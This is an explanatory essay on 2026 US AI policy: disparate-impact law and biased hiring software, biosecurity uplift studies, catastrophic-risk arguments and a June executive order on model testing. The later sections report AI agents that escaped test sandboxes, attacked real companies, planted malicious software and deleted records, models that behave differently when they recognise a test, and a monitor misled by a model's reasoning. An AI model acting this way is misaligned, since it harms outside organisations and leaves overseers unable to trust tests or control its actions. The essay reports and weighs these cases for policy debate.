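In a July letter to House Democrats, the Leadership Conference (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organisations, called on Congress to require bias testing, write disparate impact into AI legislation and leave state laws in place.

The case for federal attention rests partly on scale. Virtually all Fortune 500 companies use AI tools in hiring, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). A prejudiced manager harms the people who apply to one office, but a mistake in a screening product used by hundreds of employers can lead many of them to reject the same applicant. An applicant who blames the rejections on bad luck has no reason to complain.

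Individuals also have trouble getting the evidence. A woman rejected by the delivery company knows only her own result. To make a case, she needs the pass rates for men and women, but the company holds those figures. An agency can demand them before anyone has proved a violation, whereas a private plaintiff usually has to persuade a judge first that her case is plausible. Claims Journal reports that there has been little litigation over AI hiring tools, and cites experts who say this is because applicants don't know employers use them and because suing over new technology is difficult.

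The coalition's supporters add that the doctrine helps employers hire better people. Tech Policy Press' *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* argues that the doctrine led employers to replace arbitrary height and weight limits and unnecessary degree requirements with criteria that fit the job. In 2021 the EEOC used the doctrine to win relief for women whom an employer had refused to hire as truck drivers solely because of a test. The supporters' argument is sound when a test is useless, because the employer loses nothing by dropping it. When a test predicts performance slightly but excludes many people, the interests of employers and applicants conflict, and the law has to set how much evidence the employer must produce.

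Requiring companies to test their software is the most useful of the coalition's demands, because it would produce the evidence that rejected applicants lack. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so doing so again would add little there. It would matter more for federally funded programmes, where the doctrine depended on regulations that the administration could rescind. A sensible requirement would make the software's supplier do most of the testing, to spare small employers.

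### The objections

#### Disparate impact pushes firms towards quotas

The delivery company could easily raise its ratio from 0.6 to 0.8 and avoid a lawsuit by keeping its software and passing another 20 women regardless of their scores. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the doctrine encourages this, and that the government may not pressure employers into discrimination that it could not practise itself. Nearly every job requirement affects some group differently, so nearly every employer has reason to fear a lawsuit.

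The office relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. White candidates did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Firefighters who had passed then sued for intentional discrimination and won. The office also describes how hard it is to satisfy the EEOC's 1978 guidelines, which require an employer defending a test to document between 19 and 34 "essential" items, depending on the type of study. A small company might well find it cheaper to even out its selection rates across groups than to produce that documentation.

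The Leadership Conference replies that the law does not demand equal results. A plaintiff has to show a substantial disparity, the employer can justify it, and Title VII states that it does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. The coalition reads *Ricci* as a ruling against a city that acted on the racial totals without properly checking whether its exam was related to the job or whether a better one existed.

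Both accounts are partly right. The legal test does not require quotas, but a nervous employer may respond to the threat of a lawsuit rather than to what the test requires. The Office of Legal Counsel makes this point about New Haven, which discarded the exam even though it was unlikely to lose a disparate-impact case.

Software weakens the objection, though, because an employer can look for a fairer rule without favouring anyone. The delivery company can rerun the same 400 applications with the penalty for career breaks turned off. If more women pass and the software still predicts safe driving, the company can apply the new version to everyone, and nobody gets a job because of her sex. An employer could not easily rerun a human interviewer's judgement this way.

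The quota objection also hardly applies to uses of AI where people aren't competing for a fixed number of places. The Leadership Conference gives the examples of estimating the value of a family's home and predicting a patient's risk of cancer. Correcting a model that undervalues Black families' homes takes nothing from white families.

The disparate-impact doctrine is less certain to survive in court than the Leadership Conference suggests. In January 2026 the Conference could point out that the Supreme Court had upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, with limits meant to avoid constitutional problems. The Office of Legal Counsel has since been able to cite *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Court held that part of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The justices might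 read Title VII the same way.

#### Human deciders may be worse

A biased tool can be an improvement if the person it replaces was more biased. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. An and colleagues found differences of about the same size in language models.

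The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and some of those companies may already have been using screening software. But they show that a fair judgement of AI has to compare it with existing practice, which was far from perfect. The Leadership Conference accepts this in *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, writing that a tool which measures skills accurately might be preferable to a person who relies on stereotypes or favours applicants from their own social circle.

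This objection is a good reason not to ban hiring software or hold it to a standard that no human manager could meet, but it is a weak argument against measuring the software's bias. An employer can only know that its software is fairer than its managers by comparing them, and a company with such evidence has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

#### Intentional discrimination is still illegal

An employer that instructs its software to reject Black applicants breaks the law under Trump, as it did under Biden. The Office of Legal Counsel says plaintiffs may still use statistics as evidence of intent. For example, if a company's software passed half of white applicants and almost no equally qualified Black ones, plaintiffs could cite that gap, and the company would need to explain it.

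Software can be biased without anyone intending it. To prove intentional discrimination, a plaintiff has to show that the company acted at least partly because of the effect on a group, not just that it knew about the effect. So an employer that discovers a disparity and keeps the product because it is cheap has not necessarily intended to discriminate.

Relying on intent alone also gives companies a reason not to test their software for bias, since a plaintiff's lawyer could use the results to suggest that the company knew what it was doing. Disparate-impact liability gives companies a reason to look for problems, because they can be liable for an unjustified effect whether or not they knew about it.

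#### Political slant is also a bias

Officials who say that political slant is a form of bias have a point. A model that refuses to praise one party's politicians or distorts history treats some users worse than others, and hundreds of millions of people ask AI models for information. Civil-rights groups would be unwise to dismiss the complaint just because the administration makes it.

A neutral model is harder to define. The Leadership Conference quotes researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who argued that the "woke AI" order treats one ideological perspective as the standard for neutrality. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher, 2026) argues that a language model has no neutral default on questions of identity. A model that ignores a child's sex, for example, may misread signs of autism or attention disorders that tend to look different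 in girls and boys. This argument makes sense for conversation and diagnosis, where context helps, but it does not justify an employer letting an applicant's name change a score.

The government can address both kinds of bias, since testing a chatbot's politics does not stop anyone from comparing pass rates between groups. In one respect, the administration has worked against its own supporters. Title VII also protects men and white applicants. If an employer used a model that favoured women, as the five models in the 2025 study did, a rejected man could challenge it through disparate impact without proving that anyone meant to exclude him, but the EEOC would no longer bring that case for him.

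### What private lawsuits and states can still do

The administration has changed enforcement much more than it has changed the law. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and the doctrine still applies in housing. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, thinks the publicity could even lead to more private lawsuits.

Federally funded programmes are an important exception. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that private parties cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which covers schools, hospitals and others that receive federal money. That left enforcement to the government. Now that agencies are repealing those rules, a family that suspects a school's software of treating Black pupils unfairly may have to prove intentional discrimination or rely on another law.

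#### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important private case is against Workday, a California company whose software helps employers sort job applications. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, according to *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025). He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

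The court first had to decide whether Mobley could sue Workday, which supplied the software but did not employ him or decide to reject him. It rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that the company recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent" if they had delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing applicants, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). This potential liability gives software suppliers a reason to test a product once for all their customers.

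In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over nationwide. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that Mobley had only a "low bar" to clear at that stage. Workday then argued that federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and cited two appeals courts that had agreed, according to HR Dive. The judge refused to dismiss the claim, but a higher court could still side with Workday. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not help the company because it does not address age discrimination.

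On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the newer claims as well. She held that California's anti-discrimination law could apply to Workday's conduct at its headquarters even when the applicants and jobs were elsewhere. She also let stand a claim that the software treats details such as employment gaps as stand-ins for disability or illness. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

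These rulings do not establish that Workday's software is biased. The company denies the allegations and says that its product considers only qualifications, that it tests for harm to protected groups, and that its customers make the hiring decisions. Mobley's hundred rejections prove little by themselves, since many qualified people are turned down in a competitive job market. The plaintiffs may now be able to get data that could settle whether the software is biased, but the court has not decided that question more than three years after Mobley sued. Employers have kept using the software during that time, and Workday has not had a ruling that could clear its name.

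#### Colorado's AI law

States can fill some of the gap. Under a New York law that took effect in December 2025, a practice can be unlawful because of its discriminatory effect even if no one intended to discriminate, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. New Jersey adopted detailed rules at about the same time. Trump has told the attorney general to look for grounds to challenge such state laws.

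Colorado has moved the other way. Its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, already delayed, was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general promised not to enforce the law that summer while the legislature's replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*).

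Governor Polis signed the replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. It removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Companies must instead give notice and keep documentation when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as hiring. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that, as under the old law, only the attorney general can enforce the new one and individuals cannot sue.

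Civil-rights groups lost a good deal in this exchange, but the new law may still be useful. Colorado's older anti-discrimination statute covers disparate impact, so a tenant who learns that software influenced a rejection can use that statute to challenge it. The state also voids contract terms that make one company pay for another's discrimination, according to Holland & Knight (2026), so a software supplier can't use its contract to make a landlord pay for the supplier's biased product.

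The tenant will not learn from a notice whether the software rejects Black applicants more often than white ones with the same record. The attorney general would have to work that out from the companies' documents, and the state no longer requires companies to check for it themselves.

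## Why do advocates say misuse and catastrophic risk need government action?

Groups such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute want government to act before anyone gets hurt. A tenant rejected by biased software can at least sue under a civil-rights statute, but a lawsuit after a pandemic would come too late. These groups argue that AI models are becoming able to help with terrible crimes while the safeguards on them still fail. They also argue that a company that releases a dangerous model would pay for only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to be careful. In their view, only government can combine classified intelligence about who wants to build a weapon with the power to make every company follow the same rule.

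This is a strong argument for requiring companies to test their models and report the results, because that places little burden on them, but a much weaker one for delaying model releases for months. Experiments on biological misuse have given mixed results, and the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened during tests, with the usual safeguards switched off.

### Capable models and leaky safeguards

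The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a survey of what scientists know about advanced AI. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. The report makes no policy recommendations, so advocates can cite it for evidence but not as an endorsement of their proposals.

In one competition, they report, an AI agent found 77% of the security flaws in real software. An OpenAI model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Those safeguards were harder to defeat than earlier ones, but users could still sometimes get harmful answers. Many specialised tools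 have no safeguards. One survey of 375 AI tools for biology found safeguards on only 3%.

Testing has become less reliable too, because models now often recognise when they are being tested and can behave differently. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which officials may impose rules that achieve nothing if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

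Experts disagree widely about loss of control. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that people will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet cause a severe loss of control, but their evidence ended before December 2025 and so excludes the models and incidents of 2026.

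Criminals and spies already use AI for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says individuals ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

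The company picked its most notable cases, so they do not show how common such attacks are. None of these attackers used the company's most powerful models, perhaps because the stronger safeguards on those models worked or because the attackers did well enough with less powerful models.

### Biological misuse

The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could have helped someone develop a weapon. Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that one user wanted help with a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic blocked the request. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reported that the company also banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

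These cases do not show that anyone was building a weapon. Research on how a virus spreads can also lead to a vaccine, and Anthropic could not tell which purpose the scientists had. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company chose caution because missing a real plot could do so much harm. Some of the people it cut off may have been doing useful work.

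Two experiments from February 2026 seem to conflict on the separate question of whether AI would help a would-be attacker. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biology experience difficult problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was small, with 57 participants, and involved no laboratory work.

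In the study by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a real laboratory, attempting tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

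So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before failing.

The common explanation that a chatbot can supply knowledge but not manual skill seems to account for only part of the gap between the two studies. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's notebooks and AI conversations. On one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 people with AI had chosen the right materials, yet only 12 succeeded, which made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle. The new analysis found that only 29 had worked from a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of them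 (41%) did succeed. Many of the others had received wrong advice from the AI, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

The laboratory result is therefore weaker evidence about current models than its headline suggests. A new trial would be needed to show whether better advice leads to more successes. Rodriguez and colleagues work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, argue that inexperience is a weak defence in any case, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

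Both experiments also studied novices, whereas Anthropic's five cases involved scientists. The novices' low success rate in the laboratory is little reassurance about trained people, who already have the hands-on skill the novices lacked.

### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, companies began to disclose that AI models had attacked real computer systems during tests. OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports that one of OpenAI's test agents had escaped an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In August, the company found a fourth incident, which had taken place in January.

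Anthropic gave the models a hacking exercise and told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake let them reach the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software into a public repository that programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

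Anthropic at first treated the incidents as mostly operational failures, but after a longer investigation it called the behaviour misaligned. It concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the target was real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

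Anthropic also said that no model tried to hide its actions, worked with other models or pursued a goal beyond its exercise. The incidents therefore fall short of loss of control, but the company's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a fifth case, in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online. Because the access was deliberate, a configuration mistake cannot explain this case.

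### A company bears only part of the harm

Companies found and published most of these problems themselves, but advocates say a law is still needed, using an argument that economists make about pollution. A factory saves money by dumping waste in a river, and the people downstream suffer the harm. Economists call this harm an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion is about to release a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster costing $10 trillion. The total expected loss is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $100 million. If a safeguard costing $1 billion would remove the danger, society as a whole would come out $9 billion ahead in expectation, but the company's shareholders would be at least $900 million worse off. A company that cared only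 about profit would therefore release the model without the safeguard.

Competition makes this worse. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. A rule that applies to every American developer removes that disadvantage at home, though not against Chinese companies.

Companies do spend money on safety, because their staff would face the same pandemic as everyone else and a scandal can drive away customers long before a court orders damages. The externality argument implies only that companies will do too little. It doesn't show how far short they fall, which is one reason to make them disclose what they do.

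### What government can add

Anthropic's uncertainty about the five biology cases shows the limits of what a company can find out. It could read what the scientists typed, but it could not search their laboratories or check their names against intelligence files, as police and intelligence agencies can with the right legal authority. Bengio and colleagues note that much of the relevant information is classified, especially on how states use AI. They also warn that researchers who study whether AI helps people make weapons risk breaking national-security laws, and so often test harmless substitutes. A government can authorise the real test and keep the results secret.

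Officials can share intelligence with willing companies without a new law, but compulsion matters for unwilling ones. A company can ban a user, but it cannot stop that person from opening an account with a competitor that has weaker safeguards. In *Anthropic report*, a doctor's analysis of the biology cases, Gounder (2026) stresses that Anthropic blocked these users voluntarily and that the law sets no guardrails.

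*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) examines how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. It recommends that regulators require developers to report how much their models help with such attacks. This would restore something close to the reporting duty in Biden's executive order, with a focus on what a model lets its users do.

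Officials may not use these powers well. The federal testing institute still had little money and no permanent director in late 2026. US officials also cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, or force a developer in Beijing to follow American law. The case for government action depends on what a particular rule would achieve despite these limits, and on its drawbacks.

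### When would a delay be worth it?

Vance and his allies are right that delay harms people, so advocates need to show that a rule prevents more harm than it causes. A rough calculation with invented but plausible figures helps make this comparison.

Suppose AI produces benefits worth $500 billion a year, and a rule delays all of them by three months. The delay costs $125 billion. If the rule is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, it breaks even when it lowers the chance of that disaster by 1.25 percentage points ($125 billion divided by $10 trillion). The same division gives the break-even point for cheaper rules, such as the reporting duty in the table, which costs $100 million, a hundred times the estimated cost of the paperwork under Biden's order.

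| Rule | Assumed cost | Cut in the chance of disaster needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $125 billion | 1.25 percentage points |
| One-week delay | About $10 billion | About 0.1 points |
| Duty to report test results for a year | $100 million | 0.001 points |

Forecasts of biological disaster give some idea of whether a rule could clear these thresholds. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biology experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting. Respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after respondents saw the results of the laboratory trial.

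If the risk of an outbreak that year is about 0.2%, even a perfect rule could cut it by only 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to justify a three-month delay on that benefit alone. To be justified on the same basis, a one-week delay would have to prevent half of all such outbreaks, including laboratory accidents unrelated to AI. A reporting duty would need to prevent only one in 200.

The calculation leaves out a lot, and some of what it omits favours a longer delay. People could still use existing models while a new one is held back. If the new model would add only a fifth to AI's benefits, a three-month delay costs $25 billion and the threshold falls to 0.25 points. A rule might also protect people for several years and against several dangers, such as an outbreak and an attack on the power grid. And $10 trillion is far too low a figure for a disaster that kills most of humanity,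 because such a loss can't sensibly be priced.

Accounting for other omissions would weaken the case for delay. Some of AI's benefits are lives saved, and patients could die waiting for a better treatment during a three-month delay. Delaying every new model would also do more harm than a single delay. A rule may also fail because criminals can use a foreign model or because testers miss the problem, in which case the public would wait longer for AI's benefits without being any safer.

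### The objections

#### AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the most developed case against treating AI as an extraordinary danger in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but they think the change will take decades because organisations are slow to rebuild their work around a new tool. They also think people can stay in control throughout.

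They also doubt that safeguards in the model are the right way to stop misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to check whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check where the message comes from and where its links lead. They prefer to strengthen such defences throughout society. They think licensing a few companies to build powerful models would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

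Their point about slow adoption applies better to hospitals and insurers than to criminals, who don't have to go through procurement or satisfy regulators. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to run attacks largely without human involvement. By August 2026, the company had seen the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about defences is stronger. A hospital with well-protected computers is safer whichever model an attacker uses, and so is a city with good disease surveillance. But many of these defences also need government action, to fund the surveillance and require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Narayanan and Kapoor also want officials to collect better evidence, including reports of incidents. Kapoor helped write the International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser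 to it. They disagree with the advocates mainly about licensing and other limits on who may build or release a model.

#### Nobody knows the probabilities

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases to count, and no tested theory yields a number. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) mentions a researcher who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2030 at over 10%. No evidence could confirm or refute that figure in time to be useful.

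Even forecasts of more ordinary events can be poor. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to predict the result of the laboratory trial before it finished. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, and the virologists, who knew most about the work, predicted 40%. The actual figure was 5.2%. When respondents first estimated the chance of a major outbreak, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

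The break-even figures help because some rules make sense across most of that range and others across none of it. Even if the risk is 1%, the benefit of one year's protection against outbreaks would be less than the cost of a three-month delay. A reporting duty would need to prevent only one outbreak in a thousand to break even at that level of risk. At 0.005%, it would need to prevent one in five, which is a lot to expect from a reporting rule. Officials who do nothing are also relying on a guess that the risk is near the bottom of the range.

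Better evidence can narrow the range of estimates. The forecasters' answers moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's estimates. They said they would raise their median estimate to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Repeating the trial with each generation of models would cost very little by industry standards, and a government could pay for it.

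#### Tests are unlike ordinary use

Hong and colleagues measured the difference between a model's high scores in biology and the help it gives a beginner in the lab. Anyone who relied on the scores alone would have overestimated the danger in mid-2025. METR (2026) published one trial author's reflections on this difference.

The hacking incidents also happened under unusual conditions. Anthropic had told the models to attack something, removed their cyber safeguards and said that nothing was real. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, sees the episodes mainly as failures of containment and argues that familiar security practices still determine the outcome.

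All of this weakens the claim that a customer's chatbot might suddenly attack a company, but it does less to excuse the developers. They will keep running dangerous tests on models without safeguards because they need to know what the models can do, and these tests can harm outsiders, such as the people whose records Opus 4.7 deleted. A government could reasonably require companies to isolate such tests properly and report any escape.

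Artificial test conditions can also hide dangerous behaviour. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the recklessness its models later showed on real systems. One of its newer monitoring tools would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated.

#### Companies gain from exaggeration

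A developer that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Ortutay pointed out that Anthropic published its misuse report while preparing to sell shares to the public. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, an analyst mocked Anthropic for presenting its break-ins as proof that it was better than OpenAI. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, whose article Portside republished, wondered whether the warnings were hype before a stock-market listing and guessed that the truth was "somewhere in the middle".

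Suspicion of the companies' motives is healthy, but it does not explain some of the evidence well. A company does little to impress investors by announcing that its model deleted a stranger's records, or by admitting two months later that its first explanation was too generous. Some of the evidence also comes from outside the companies. Britain's institute reported its own incident, and the laboratory trial, run by researchers with no model to sell, found less danger than most forecasters expected.

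Whether companies exaggerate the danger or play it down, the public needs someone else to measure it. Companies may have more reason to play it down once they have shareholders to reassure. Someone who distrusts Anthropic's account of its models has a good reason to want government testers with access to the transcripts.

#### Liability law is the better remedy

Legislators could make developers pay for the harm their models cause instead of writing rules in advance, leaving developers to decide how to prevent that harm. This appeals to people who doubt that officials can keep up with the technology. If the law also required insurance, insurers would have to put a price on the risk and could charge careless developers more.

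Liability could work well for ordinary harms. A business that loses money because an AI agent deleted its files can measure the loss and sue. Cases are more complicated when several companies share the blame, such as when one built the model, another built the application, and a third ignored a warning. Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law is adequate, partly because victims often cannot trace an injury to a particular design choice and companies keep much of the relevant information private.

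Insurance raises the amount a developer can pay, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion, so the gap in the externality example would shrink but not close. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Since 1957 it has required reactor operators to arrange accident coverage and has capped their liability, and federal regulators still license and inspect the plants.

Liability also works better when someone keeps records of incidents. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, even by the company whose model caused it, so a victim could hardly have sued before then. A duty to look for and report such incidents would give courts the evidence they need without prescribing how developers build models.

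## Why did the administration return to testing advanced models in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Until then, the administration had mostly left testing advanced models to a small voluntary programme. By mid-June Trump had told the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which new models needed special scrutiny, and the Commerce Department had forced two models off the market.

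This change disproves the claim that officials ignore AI misuse, but it supports the complaint that they had not prepared for it. Commerce acted seven weeks before the government's own deadline for deciding which models were dangerous enough to review.

### How Mythos changed minds

Most large programs contain undiscovered flaws, and some of these let an attacker take over a computer unless an engineer finds and repairs them first. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could find highly complicated flaws and work out how to exploit them, so hackers would need much less time to prepare an attack. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws by early June.

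About 50 companies had access to the preview at first. According to Platformer, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to raise that number to 120, while the NSA used the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. Senator Cruz had called catastrophic AI dangers "all theoretical" in 2024, but by spring 2026 officials could watch a model search for flaws in software that government offices use every day.

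The administration was fighting Anthropic at the same time. In February the company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude to run autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk". Some officials were therefore trying to remove Anthropic's models from government while others were trying to give more agencies access to Mythos.

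Other events also made a change of policy easier. The Week's *AI*, a round-up of commentary, cites a journalist at The Verge who noted that other countries had begun writing AI rules and that David Sacks had lost his job as Trump's AI adviser in March. Klare adds that some models had evaded their guardrails, but companies only began disclosing the best-known cases, which were break-ins, on 21 July, too late to explain what Trump signed in June. Sacks's departure removed an opponent of testing but did not provide a new reason to test, so Mythos was probably the main cause.

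In early May the Commerce Department's testing institute, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. That week Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were considering an executive order on models that could create security holes. According to Goldman, he told Fox Business that companies would release these models "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

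Under the system Hassett described, a drug company has to show through trials that its product is safe and effective, and it may not sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Neither Biden's executive order nor the one Trump signed four weeks after Hassett's comments included a comparable requirement for AI models.

### What Trump ordered in June

Trump refused to sign an earlier draft of the executive order on 21 May and cancelled an Oval Office event with technology executives. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive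 Order* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. Competition with China seems to have led the administration to shorten the review rather than abandon it.

The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The process works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyberattacks and similar tasks. They also had to choose the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
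2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building has reached that level. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. A power company, for example, could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers had anything as good.

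The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. For example, if the partners then had exclusive access for three weeks, a developer that used the full process would release the model to the public after about seven weeks.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. Trump included a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under this part of the order. The order also sets no standard that a model must meet before release. If the NSA finds that a model is very good at hacking, officials can warn the developer and help choose the model's first users, but the order gives them no power to stop the release.

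Other parts of the order strengthen defences outside the models, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Trump told agencies to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. He also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, and prosecutors to prioritise cases in which criminals use AI to break into computers.

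#### The missing institute

The order does not mention CAISI, which had tested more models than any other civilian government office. Its parent agency, NIST, is only one of the bodies the lead agencies must consult. A source told Axios that CAISI had also been instructed to take down its announcement of the May agreements while the White House worked on the order. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* quotes Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, who said people would ask whether CAISI's role was shrinking or simply changing.

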